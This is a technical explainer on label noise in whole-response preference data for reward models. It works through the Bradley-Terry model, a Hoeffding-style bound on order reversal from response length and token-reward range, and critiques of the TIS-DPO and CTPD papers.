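# Label noise in preference data over whole responses, and how it affects reward models

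## Preference labels, reward models and the meanings of label noise

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good people would find the response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model learns from comparisons in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. If the annotator picks A, the whole-response label, also called a sequence-level label, records only that A is better than B, with no judgement of their parts.

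An answer of a few paragraphs contains several hundred tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but a single preference label covers all of them. Parts of the better answer may be poor, annotators make mistakes, and some pairs of answers are too close in quality to rank confidently. Researchers call all three problems "label noise", but a result about one often doesn't apply to another.

### How comparisons become scores

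*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical collection of preference data at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, saw two candidate replies at each turn and chose the more helpful and honest one. They could also indicate how strongly they preferred it. The researchers dropped every comparison at the weakest strength and gave the rest equal weight, so the remaining labels did not reflect how strong each preference was.

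The usual way to get scores out of such labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden true score r, and that an annotator prefers A to B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns a difference of scores into a probability. A difference of zero gives one half, and a large positive difference gives nearly 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard training recipe: take many labelled pairs and adjust the network to minimise the average of

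loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin.

If a reward model scores two responses 1.2 and 0.2, the margin is 1, and the predicted probability that the annotator chooses the first is σ(1) = 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the annotator does choose the first and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if the annotator chooses the second. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so a surprising label pushes the margin down almost three times as strongly as an expected label pushes it up.

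A reward model learns the size of the gap between two responses from how often annotators prefer each one. At a margin of 1, each label for the first response contributes an upward correction proportional to 0.27, and each label for the second contributes a downward correction proportional to 0.73. If 73 of 100 annotators choose the first response and 27 the second, these corrections cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73). If all 100 chose the first, no finite margin would minimise the loss, and training would keep widening it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, some labels should therefore contradict the true order, and those labels carry information about the size of the gap.

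Scores have no fixed zero, because adding 5 to both leaves the margin the same, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*. They also show that the Bradley-Terry model can represent a set of preferences if and only if each response can be given a positive number h such that the odds of A over B equal h(A)/h(B). Odds must therefore multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1. People's preferences need not be that consistent, so there may be no true score to recover. When they are inconsistent, minimising the loss gives the Bradley-Terry model whose probabilities are closest to the real ones on average over the compared pairs (closest in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between distributions).

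### Splitting a score into tokens

An ordinary reward model gives a single score for the whole response, usually computed from the network's state at the final token, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. A theory of how quality varies within a response therefore has to assume that each token contributes a reward and that these rewards combine into the response's score. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) lists among its assumptions that the response's score is a linear combination of per-token rewards.

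Two ways of combining are in use. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, put the summed score of each response into the Bradley-Terry model. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, compare average scores. An invented pair shows the difference:

| Response | Per-token rewards | Summed score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.4, −0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.3, 0.3, −0.7, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
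| B with six more tokens | as B, then 0.2 six times | 1.4 | 0.14 |

A scores higher than the short B whether token scores are summed or averaged. The margin is 1.0 for the sums but only 0.19 for the averages, which gives A a preference probability of just σ(0.19) = 0.55. Adding six mediocre tokens to B raises its total above A's but leaves its average below A's, so whether the longer B ranks above A depends on the scoring rule.

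Bounds on label noise use three quantities. The token-reward range c is the largest possible per-token reward minus the smallest. If the table includes both extremes, c = 0.5 − (−0.7) = 1.2. The per-token gap δ is the expected difference between the two responses' average scores, and the total gap D is the expected difference between their summed scores. If both responses have length n, D = nδ.

A preferred response can contain a bad token, and a rejected one can consist mostly of good tokens. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. One answer names Canberra as the capital of Australia and adds that it was a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. The other reads, "The capital of Australia is Sydney, as it is the largest city." The mistake in the second answer is the word "Sydney", and the remark about size is fluent and does little harm by itself. If the Canberra answer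 also gave a false founding date, it would still win, and the false date would enter the training data as part of a chosen response.

Whole-response labels cannot determine which split is right, however many are collected. Five tokens at 0.24 each would also give A its total of 1.2, with no bad token. The 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues gives the general result that shifting reward between neighbouring tokens leaves every preference probability unchanged if the shifts cancel over the whole response. Such shifts do change the range c, so c depends on the assumed split as much as on the text, which makes it hard to measure.

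### Direct preference optimization

Many experiments on label noise use direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of training a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. It trains the language model itself on the same chosen and rejected responses. DPO gives a response y to a prompt x the implicit score β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the response's probability under the model being trained, π_ref(y|x) is its probability under a fixed reference model (usually the model before DPO training), and β is a constant that controls how far the trained model may move from the reference. These scores go into the same logistic loss. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so the score is β times a sum of log-ratios, one per token, and these log-ratios act as per-token rewards.

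*From r to Q* describes a model trained by DPO on whole-summary labels for Reddit posts. The researchers took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed two facts, the salary and the level of the position. The log-ratios were low at the changed words and roughly unchanged elsewhere, although no one had labelled individual words. The example is suggestive, but it is qualitative and has no error rate. DPO experiments also usually report how good the resulting language model is, so applying their findings to the accuracy of a reward model requires a further inference.

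### Four things that papers call noise

Order reversal arises before annotation. If per-token rewards vary by chance, the response with the higher expected average may have the lower average in a particular draw. Liu and colleagues call the chance of this "the probability of data noise" and bound it in terms of response length and token-reward range. An annotator who reads both responses and picks the one that actually turned out better still labels the pair correctly. The reversal becomes an error when the label is fixed in advance. Pukdee and colleagues mention such a design, in which developers synthesise comparisons from a "good" generator and a "bad" one, and the good generator's response counts as chosen even when it is the worse of the two.

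A label flip is a recorded label that contradicts the true order of the pair, and the flip rate ε is the share of such labels. In the simplest model, every label flips with the same probability ε regardless of content, as might happen through a misclick or a swapped spreadsheet column. Zhu and colleagues call this ε-mislabeled noise. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) simulates it with a "random noise oracle".

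If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model on a pair of responses whose scores differ by 1, and 10% of their labels are then flipped at random, the better response wins 68% of the time instead of 73%, and the margin that fits those labels falls from 1 to 0.78. The reduction is larger at a gap of 4, where the fitted margin falls to about 2.05. At this flip rate, no gap can produce a fitted margin above log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20. As long as the flip rate ε is below one half, the better response still gets the higher score, but flipping distorts the spacing between scores.

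Gap-dependent flips occur even when annotators make no mistakes. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, a label contradicts the true order with probability σ(−gap), which is 0.38 at a gap of 0.5, 0.27 at 1 and 0.12 at 2. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry model, with no mistakes added, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless order. The rate would be the same if every pair had a gap of about 0.68.

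Simulations usually add a parameter that scales the gap before applying σ. Zhu and colleagues multiply the gap by a constant α and call the result α-uncertain noise, while Gao and colleagues divide it by a temperature. To make 20% of labels wrong, Gao and colleagues needed a temperature of 0.9 on Reddit summaries but only 0.53 on Anthropic's dialogues, each relative to the scores of that dataset's own reference reward model. It is therefore hard to infer much about annotators from a flip rate alone, since 20% could come from careless people judging easy pairs or careful people judging hard ones.

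Real labels look at least compatible with the gap-dependent model. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness labels predicted held-out choices about as accurately as the logistic curve implies, which is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) for a score difference of Δ. This is limited evidence for gap-dependent noise, because fixed-rate flips shrink the fitted margins, and a model with suitably shrunken margins can be just as well calibrated. Zhu and colleagues ran a small but more direct check. They divided 128 pairs in half by how clearly a language model separated the two responses before any preference training. A reward model agreed with the dataset's order on 82.8% of the well-separated half and 59.4% of the close half. Some of that difference may come from the reward model's own errors, which would also be more common on close pairs.

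Annotators can also disagree because they want different things, without anyone making an error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reserves the word "noise" for inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes, and calls disagreement "signal" when annotators must draw on their own beliefs and experience. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined disagreements in two human-labelled datasets and found that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt played a part in over 75% of them. For example, a request to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server could fairly be read in more than one way, and one response described itself as a robust and scalable server while the other displayed the database's command prompt.

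In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), twenty Malaysian participants marked each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, instead of having to choose between them. Three people rated each prompt. For 85 of 107 prompts (79%), two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three raters. A pairwise label comparing two such responses would have marked one as worse, even though most raters found each acceptable. The paper's opening example is the year of Malaysia's independence. 1957 is right for the Federation of Malaya, while 1963 is when Malaysia was formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. The prompts were designed to cover value-laden situations, so 79% is not an estimate for ordinary requests.

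The Bradley-Terry model can represent a split vote only as a small gap between the two responses' rewards. Fifty annotators who strongly prefer A and fifty who strongly prefer B produce about the same tally as a hundred who choose at random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that people also answer when they have no underlying preference, so some annotators may be choosing at random. Reward models often fail to learn even the small gap. Zhang and colleagues found that their Bradley-Terry models gave divided pairs gaps similar to those of pairs on which annotators agreed, even when they trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote.

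Published noise rates combine these meanings. The 20–40% that Gao and colleagues quote for preference data pools human annotators, AI annotators and reward models, and it counts any departure from a reference judgement as noise. Three questions remain for anyone training on whole-response labels. Does a longer response make the label less reliable, and does the answer depend on whether scores are summed or averaged? Does a wide range of token rewards make the label less reliable? What can a data collector do about either effect, given that closer attention removes careless mistakes but doesn't change how close the two responses are?

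## A bound on label noise from response length and token-reward range

A response's average score is a mean over all its tokens, and the mean of many independent quantities tends to stay close to its expected value. If one of two responses has the higher expected average, chance is therefore less likely to put it behind when both responses are long, or when each token's reward can vary only a little. Liu and colleagues put both effects into one formula, Theorem 1 of TIS-DPO, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025:

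P(S_w ≤ S_l) ≤ exp( −2(E[S_w] − E[S_l])² / (c_w²/n_w + c_l²/n_l) ).

S_w and S_l are the average scores of the winning and the losing response, n_w and n_l are their lengths in tokens, and c_w and c_l are their token-reward ranges. E[·] stands for an expected value, so E[S_w] − E[S_l] is the per-token gap δ. The left side is the probability of order reversal, including ties. (The published formula adds up c²/n² over the tokens of each response. Every token of a response has the same range in the theorem, so the sum comes to c²/n.)

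If both responses have length n and range c, the right side simplifies to exp(−nδ²/c²). The bound depends on δ and c only through their ratio, so multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change it. For very short responses, the bound is almost uninformative. For example, it is 0.89 for the invented responses A and B of the previous section, which have five and four tokens, a range of 1.2 and a gap of 0.19.

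### Deriving the bound

The proof in the appendix of TIS-DPO uses McDiarmid's inequality, a general result about functions of many independent random inputs. Suppose that changing input i alone, with all the others held fixed, can never change the function f by more than d_i. Then for any t > 0,

P(f ≤ E[f] − t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σ d_i²).

The difference f = S_w − S_l depends on the n_w + n_l token rewards. If no single token reward can change f much, f rarely falls far below its expected value.

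Each token in the winning response makes up 1/n_w of the average, and its reward can change by at most c_w, so it can move f by at most c_w/n_w. Over all n_w tokens, the squares of these limits add up to n_w × (c_w/n_w)² = c_w²/n_w. The losing response adds c_l²/n_l in the same way. For example, with 200 tokens in each response and a range of 2, one token can move f by at most 0.01, and the 400 squared limits of 0.0001 add up to 0.04.

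The expected value of f is δ, and an order reversal means that f is zero or less, so f must be at least δ below its expected value. Setting t = δ in McDiarmid's inequality gives the theorem.

McDiarmid's inequality also covers functions much more complicated than an average. For a difference of averages, Wassily Hoeffding's older inequality, published in 1963, gives the same result. In the form given in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, a sum of independent bounded variables exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/Σ(b_i − a_i)²), where a_i and b_i are the lower and upper limits of variable i.

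Hoeffding's argument shows why the range enters as a square and where independence comes in. It rests on a lemma, which TU Berlin's *Hoeffding's Inequality* gives as follows: if X has mean zero and always lies between a and b, then E[e^(sX)] ≤ exp(s²(b − a)²/8) for every number s. Let Z be the amount by which f falls short of its expected value, and let V be the sum of squared effects, c_w²/n_w + c_l²/n_l. For any positive s, the probability that Z reaches δ is at most e^(−sδ) E[e^(sZ)]. Z is a sum with one term per token. If the terms are independent, E[e^(sZ)] splits into a product with one factor per token, and the lemma limits each factor. Together this gives

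P(Z ≥ δ) ≤ exp(−sδ + s²V/8).

The right side is smallest at s = 4δ/V, where it equals exp(−2δ²/V), the bound in the theorem. The splitting step requires independence.

### A worked example

With a token-reward range of c = 2 and a per-token gap of δ = 0.2, the winning response is better by a tenth of the range per token, on average.

| Length of one response | Length of the other | Range c | Bound on order reversal |
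|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 200 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 500 | 2 | 0.007 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 500 | 2 | 0.40 |

Halving the range lowers the bound as much as quadrupling the length, because the exponent contains n/c². The bound falls below 5% when each response has about 300 tokens, or about 1,200 if the gap is half as large.

When the lengths differ, the bound depends mostly on the shorter response. In the last row, the 50-token response contributes 4/50 = 0.08 to the denominator and the 500-token response only 0.008, which gives the same bound as two responses of about 91 tokens each. Even if the longer response were infinitely long, so that its score was known perfectly, the bound would fall only from 0.40 to 0.37.

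These values of c and δ are illustrative, not measured.

### Conditions behind the theorem

TIS-DPO states the theorem without mentioning independence, although the proof requires it. A simple example shows that the theorem fails without it. Suppose all tokens in a response share one coin toss. On heads, each reward is 1 above its expected value, and on tails, each is 1 below. Every token still has a range of 2, and the winning response still has an expected lead of 0.2. The order reverses whenever the winning response gets tails and the losing response gets heads. This happens 25% of the time at any length, whereas the formula gives a limit of 0.7% at 500 tokens.

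Tokens in real text are partly dependent on each other, which puts them somewhere between full independence and a single outcome shared by every token. Liu and colleagues define a token's reward given the prompt and all the tokens before it, so full independence seems unlikely. For example, an answer that has just named the wrong capital will probably go on to describe the wrong city.

A weaker condition than independence would be enough. Kazuoki Azuma's extension of Hoeffding's inequality allows tokens to depend on one another, provided that each token's expected reward stays the same whatever came before it. The "optimal dataset" that Liu and colleagues define right after the theorem has this property, with one expected reward for all tokens of winning responses and a lower one for all tokens of losing responses. The bound therefore holds on that dataset with the same constants. But they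 introduce the dataset as an ideal that real data do not meet, so this does not show that the theorem holds for real training data.

The expected gap also has to be positive, because the formula squares it and so gives the same value for +0.2 and −0.2. If the response labelled as the winner is expected to be worse by 0.2, then at 500 tokens each it will have the lower score at least 99.3% of the time, but the formula still gives 0.7%. Just before the theorem, Liu and colleagues write that they expect the winning response to have the higher average reward. Because the theorem assumes this, it cannot be used to detect a dataset in which many labels are reversed.

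The rewards must also be bounded. In DPO, the per-token rewards are log-ratios of probabilities, which have no natural limit, so a token to which one model assigns a very low probability can produce a huge value. A single extreme token among the possible outputs is enough to increase c, however rarely it occurs. If c rises from 2 to 4, the bound for two 200-token responses rises from 0.14 to 0.61.

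The theorem applies to a random process that produces pairs, such as the "good" and "bad" generators of the previous section, and it directly limits the share of wrong labels in that process. Once two texts and a scoring rule are fixed, S_w and S_l are fixed numbers, so the probability of reversal is either 0 or 1.

The formula has no term for an annotator, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* models one explicitly. In its basic model, the annotator always prefers the response with the larger true reward, so order reversals cause no wrong labels. The paper then adds a separate noise parameter that makes labels less sensitive to reward differences. Its lower bound for a limited number of comparisons depends on the size of this parameter relative to the variation in true rewards.

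In the example with c = 2 and δ = 0.2, the probability of order reversal at 500 tokens is at most 0.7%. An annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model and compares two average scores that differ by 0.2 picks the worse response with probability σ(−0.2), or 45%. If all rewards are multiplied by ten, the annotator's error rate drops to σ(−2), or 12%, but the bound stays at 0.7%. The same bound is therefore compatible with both very noisy and fairly clean labels.

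### How far the bound lies above the actual probability

The bound has to hold for every distribution of token rewards within the given range, so it can be far above the actual chance of reversal for a particular one. Suppose the token rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5. If each response has 50 tokens with independent rewards, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(2/50) = 0.1. The expected gap of 0.2 is then two standard deviations, and under a normal approximation the chance of reversal is about 2%, compared with the bound of 61%.

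At 200 tokens the two figures differ by a larger factor, with a normal approximation of about 0.003% and a bound of 14%. The bound is loose partly because it allows for the most widely spread rewards that fit within the range. With a range of 2, the standard deviation is at most 1, which occurs when each token's reward is equally likely to be at either end. The normal approximation for 50 tokens is then 16%, still only about a quarter of the bound.

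The rest comes from the inequality itself. Bentkus (2004) recounts in *On Hoeffding's inequalities* that nobody improved Hoeffding's results until 1995, when Michel Talagrand added missing factors to two of them. A practical remedy is Bennett's inequality, which uses the standard deviation as well as the range. For 50 tokens with a standard deviation of 0.5, it gives a bound of 17% if no token's reward differs from its expected value by more than 1. But it requires an estimate of the standard deviation, which is no easier to get for unobserved rewards than an estimate of the range.

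The bound's looseness would be harmless if the theorem were used only as a guarantee, but Liu and colleagues introduce it as evidence that greater fluctuations in token rewards make noise more likely. An upper bound can't show that. When c increases, the bound on the reversal probability increases, but the probability itself may rise, fall or stay the same, as long as it doesn't exceed the bound.

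Label noise can fall even when the token-reward range widens. Consider two datasets, both with 50 independent tokens per response and a gap of 0.2. In the first, each token's reward is 0.5 above or 0.5 below its expected value with equal probability, so the range is 1. The bound is 14%, and the exact probability of reversal is 2.8%. In the second, each token's reward equals its expected value 96% of the time and is 1 above or 1 below it 2% of the time each. The range is now 2 and the bound rises to 61%, but the order reverses in only about one in 100,000 pairs because large deviations are rare.

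The intuition behind the claim is still reasonable if "fluctuation" means standard deviation instead of range. If tokens are independent and the gap stays the same, doubling the standard deviation from 0.5 to 1 raises the approximate reversal probability at 50 tokens from 2% to 16%. This estimate follows from the normal approximation and doesn't require the theorem.

### A reversed reading in the paper itself

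A greater difference in average rewards between the winning and losing responses lowers the bound, because the squared difference is in the numerator of a negative exponent. With 200 tokens in each response and a token-reward range of 2, the bound is 0.61 for a difference of 0.1, 0.14 for 0.2, and 0.0003 for 0.4. Liu and colleagues explain this correctly in the appendix of TIS-DPO, but directly below the theorem in the main text they mistakenly write that a greater difference means more noise in the data and less stable optimisation.

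The mistake seems to be left over from an earlier draft. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and colleagues stated a different theorem with the same sentence beneath it:

P(S_w ≤ S_l) ≤ exp(−2n_w t²/(b_w − a_w)²) + exp(−2n_l t²/(b_l − a_l)²).

Here a and b are the limits of the token rewards, and t is "a chosen constant". The expected gap does not appear, so this formula could not support the sentence either. Taken literally, the earlier theorem is also false, since choosing an enormous t would imply that noise is impossible. It becomes valid if t is half the expected gap, because the order can reverse only if the winning average falls at least that far below its expected value or the losing average rises at least that far above its own. For two 200-token responses with c = 2 and δ = 0.2, it then gives 0.74, against 0.14 from the published version. The new theorem was an improvement,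 but the sentence remained in the paper, and the slides that Liu and colleagues prepared for ICLR in April 2025 repeat it.

Perhaps the sentence was meant to be about differences among the rewards inside a response. That would fit the lines before the theorem and the conclusion Liu and colleagues then draw from it, that rewards should be consistent across all positions. But that conclusion doesn't follow either, because rewards can differ from one position to the next without any of them being random. Response A in the previous section had token rewards of 0.4, 0.4, −0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. If A's rewards are always exactly these, and B's are fixed too, A's average beats B's every time, even though A's rewards differ between positions.

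The confusion probably comes from c. The theorem uses a single interval for all the tokens of a response, which must be wide enough to cover both the best and worst positions. Differences between positions therefore increase c as if they were random variation. McDiarmid's inequality allows each input its own range, so the single interval is unnecessary. Suppose the expected rewards in two 200-token responses differ so much between positions that the single interval needs a width of 2, but each individual token can vary by only 0.5. With a gap of 0.2, the bound is 0.14 using the single interval and about 10⁻¹⁴ using separate ranges.

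### From tokens to spans

*CTPD* (Nguyen, Phi and colleagues, 2026), the only later paper that appears to build on the theorem, extends it from tokens to longer pieces of text. The method trains a small language model, the student, to take on the preferences of a larger one, the teacher. The two models may split the same sentence into different tokens, which rules out matching them token by token. CTPD therefore uses aligned spans, which are stretches of text that start and end at the same characters for both models. A span's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards.

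The span-level theorem has the same form as the one in TIS-DPO, with n as the number of spans, c as the range of a span's reward and S as the average reward per span. Nguyen and colleagues state that the rewards must be independent and bounded, but not that the expected gap must be positive.

Grouping tokens into spans can weaken the bound considerably for the same text. Take two responses of 200 tokens each, with a token-reward range of 2 and a per-token gap of 0.2, and divide each into 50 spans of four tokens. The expected gap per span is now 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the range of a span's reward can be as large as 4 × 2 = 8. The bound becomes

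exp(−50 × 0.8²/8²) = exp(−0.5) = 0.61,

where the token version gave 0.14. The gap and the range both grow by a factor of four and cancel, while the number of independent units falls from 200 to 50. In general, spans of k tokens can divide the exponent by k. The text, its scores and the actual probability of reversal are the same in both calculations.

The span version gives a weaker bound but assumes less. The token version needs all 200 rewards to be independent, while the span version needs independence only between spans, so the four token rewards inside a span can depend on one another. If they rise and fall together, the 0.14 bound is not justified and 0.61 is the correct figure to use. If they tend to offset one another, so that a span's reward never varies by more than 4, the span version also gives 0.14.

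The average score per span depends on how many spans a response has. Suppose two responses have 60 tokens each and total scores of 12 and 10. The first scores higher both in total and on average per token. But if the first has 60 spans and the second only 40, their averages per span are 0.20 and 0.25, so the second scores higher by that measure. The number of spans depends on where the two models place their token boundaries, which is unrelated to the quality of the text. The event S_w ≤ S_l in the span theorem can therefore occur even when the winning response is better.

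Nguyen and colleagues introduce the theorem to support the claim that large fluctuations in span rewards within a response are a sign of label noise in the preference data. The theorem doesn't support this claim, for the same reasons that apply to tokens. Some spans contain the facts an answer depends on and others are connecting phrases, so span rewards will fluctuate even in a perfectly labelled answer.

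Swapping the labels of a pair changes which response counts as the winner but leaves both texts unchanged. Under any fixed way of scoring spans, the rewards fluctuate exactly as much after the swap as before it, so the amount of fluctuation can't reveal a flip that happens at random, such as a misclick. The flip does reverse the sign of the winner's reward minus the loser's, which would be a better signal for finding wrong labels.

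The experiments in CTPD don't test the claim. Nguyen and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback Binarized, which has over 63,000 preference pairs, and compared models on six standard benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. They did not identify wrong labels or compare span rewards between correctly and incorrectly labelled pairs. The closest experiment replaced the method's span weights, which it computes from estimated rewards, with random numbers between −1 and 1. The larger student model's average benchmark score fell from 67.42 to 54.80. But about half of the random weights were negative, and a negative weight reverses the direction of training for its span. A large drop would be expected even if fluctuating rewards had nothing to do with wrong labels.

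## When longer responses make labels more or less reliable

Liu and colleagues say in an appendix that response length affects how reliable the rewards are, but not whether longer responses make them more or less reliable. That depends on how the gap between two responses changes as the responses get longer. The gap per token may stay the same, so that the total gap grows, or the total gap may stay the same while the number of tokens grows.

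### A fixed gap per token or a fixed gap in total

For two responses of equal length n and token-reward range c, a constant per-token gap δ gives the bound exp(−nδ²/c²) on the probability of order reversal. It applies to summed and average scores alike, because at equal lengths the sum is n times the average and both rank the pair the same way. If the total gap D stays constant instead, the per-token gap is D/n, and the bound becomes

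exp(−D²/(nc²)).

The length is now in the denominator, so the bound gets worse as responses get longer. The table compares the two cases for c = 2. The "probability" columns assume independent token rewards with a standard deviation of 0.5 and use a normal approximation.

| Length of each response | Bound, per-token gap 0.2 | Probability | Bound, total gap 10 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
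| 50 | 0.61 | 2% | 0.61 | 2% |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.003% | 0.88 | 16% |
| 500 | 0.007 | under 10⁻⁹ | 0.95 | 26% |

Liu and colleagues do not work out either case. These figures, like the other worked examples below, are calculations from the stated formulas and assumptions, not measurements. The probability columns show that actual reversals also become more common when the total gap is fixed.

Random variation in the summed scores grows with the square root of the length, because high and low token rewards partly cancel. The total gap must grow at the same rate to keep the bound unchanged, so if responses become four times as long, the gap has to double. A total gap that grows in proportion to length grows faster than the variation, and a constant one becomes smaller relative to it.

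Extra tokens make labels less reliable only if their rewards vary. Suppose two 50-token responses with a total reward gap of 10 each gain 150 tokens of routine text, and the reward of each added token can vary by only 0.2. The bound rises from 0.61 to 0.62 if it uses a separate range for each token, but to 0.88 if it uses the original tokens' range for all of them.

If one writer is consistently clearer than another, every further paragraph adds evidence of the difference, which resembles the case of a fixed per-token gap. A single decisive error in a long answer is closer to a fixed total gap. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. The first sentence of each answer settles which one is right, and a longer explanation wouldn't make the right answer more correct.

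Multi-step reasoning fits neither formula well. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines correctness so that an argument with an error in one step remains erroneous whatever steps follow. Good later steps can't compensate for the error, although they could in a sum or an average. Suppose we compare solutions from two solvers, one that makes an error in 1% of steps and another in 2%, independently. With 10 steps, the weaker solver has the correct solution in 32% of the pairs where exactly one solution is correct. With 200 steps, this falls to 10%, but in 85% of all pairs both solutions are wrong, so a label that prefers one of them has little to do with correctness.

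### Where the differences between responses lie

Qi and colleagues argue that the early tokens contain most of the preference signal. They used the implicit scores of a DPO-trained language model to predict which response in a pair the dataset marked as better, cutting both responses off at various points. Predictions from the opening alone agreed well with the labels, although agreement kept rising as they included more text. The model's next-token probabilities differed most from those of its reference model at the start of a response, and the difference shrank as the response went on. Reward models that they trained on the first half of each response also did about as well as models trained on full responses, including on a dataset of human-written responses.

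Openings can work well even if quality differences are spread evenly through the responses. With the same gap of 0.2 and standard deviation of 0.5 as in the table, the first 100 tokens of two 200-token responses would be enough to rank them correctly 99.8% of the time, so the second half adds little. Comparing first halves with last halves would help show whether the differences are evenly spread or concentrated early, but Qi and colleagues always kept the opening.

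The comparison with the reference model has a different weakness. Late in a response, both models are continuing the same text, so they may predict the next word similarly even if the passage is much better than the one in the rejected response. Qi and colleagues also acknowledge that DPO itself may have trouble learning preferences beyond the first tokens.

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, controlled the position of the differences. For 100 instructions, they generated responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and made two copies of each. They inserted one false or harmful statement per 1,000 tokens into one copy, and similar but correct or harmless statements at the same places in the other. Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model that outputs a single score, was more accurate when the false or harmful statements came near the end. GPT-4o, which they used as a judge, was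 more accurate when those statements came at the beginning or end than when they came in the middle.

This experiment shows where a judge detects errors, not where errors usually occur, so it doesn't refute Qi and colleagues. It does show that a reward model can be more sensitive to the end of a response than to its opening. Huang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the training pairs differ mostly in their later parts.

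The kind of token also matters. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, found that just 69 distinct tokens make up 55.1% of all response tokens in Anthropic's dialogue data. Such frequent tokens are mostly words like "the" and "of", punctuation and formatting marks, and they appear in chosen and rejected responses alike. The researchers then edited the responses and had an existing reward model, PairRM, compare the edited versions:

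| Text given to PairRM | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Full responses | 67.8% |
| Frequent tokens only | 51.7% |
| Frequent tokens deleted | 61.4% |
| Same number of random tokens deleted | 56.7% |

The result for frequent tokens alone may be near chance partly because PairRM can't handle input made up mostly of articles and commas. The two deletion results are easier to compare, since both leave broken text of similar length. Deleting frequent tokens lowered accuracy by 6.4 percentage points and deleting random ones lowered it by 11.1, which suggests that frequent tokens carry some of the preference signal, but less than random tokens do.

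*ConfPO* (2025) reports a similar concentration in training, where a few tokens produced large updates and most produced very small ones. Training only on tokens that the model predicted with high confidence barely improved results or even made them worse. However, this is weaker evidence about where people see quality, because a token that a model predicts confidently tends to produce a small update whether or not readers care about it.

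Longer responses can still make labels more reliable when only a minority of tokens matter. If one token in every five is informative throughout a response, the total gap grows in proportion to length, just as it does when every token contributes. Length stops helping if the number of informative tokens stays the same while the rest of the text grows and varies. None of these experiments measured how the total gap between ordinary responses changes with length, which would show which case applies.

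### When sums and averages disagree

Sums and averages can also rank responses differently at realistic lengths, as they did for the short responses A and B. For example, a 50-token response with an expected reward of 0.3 per token has an expected total of 15, while a 200-token response with 0.1 per token has an expected total of 20. The longer response is better by the sum, but the shorter one is better by the average.

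Random variation in token rewards usually leaves this disagreement in place. With independent rewards and a standard deviation of 0.5, the shorter response has the higher average in 99.4% of draws, while the longer response has the higher total in about 74%. So in at least 73% of draws, either label is correct under one scoring rule and wrong under the other.

Summed scores also depend on the zero point of the per-token reward. Subtracting 0.1 from every token's reward changes the totals from 15 and 20 to 10 and 0, which reverses the order. The averages become 0.2 and 0, so their gap stays at 0.2. A small shift in every token's reward can therefore decide which response has the higher total, unless the responses are equally long, in which case both totals change by the same amount.

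Training methods also differ in whether they use sums or averages. Saini and colleagues explain that DPO uses sums, while a related method, SimPO, uses the average log-probability per token. Liu and colleagues use both, because their theorem compares average rewards but they derive their training objective from a Bradley-Terry model of summed rewards. A pair of responses with different lengths can therefore count as noise under their theorem even though its label is correct under the model behind their objective. Neither rule describes how annotators respond to length.

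### Tokens that move together

Dependence between tokens weakens the benefit of length. Suppose that the tokens of a 200-token response move together in blocks of ten, so that all the rewards in a block are high or low at once. The response then has only 20 independent parts. With c = 2 and δ = 0.2, the bound rises from 0.14 to

exp(−20 × 0.2²/2²) = 0.82.

With the earlier standard deviation of 0.5, the approximate probability of reversal rises from 0.003% to 10%. Doubling the length to 400 tokens would still lower this probability, since it gives 40 blocks, but the same reliability now requires ten times as many tokens.

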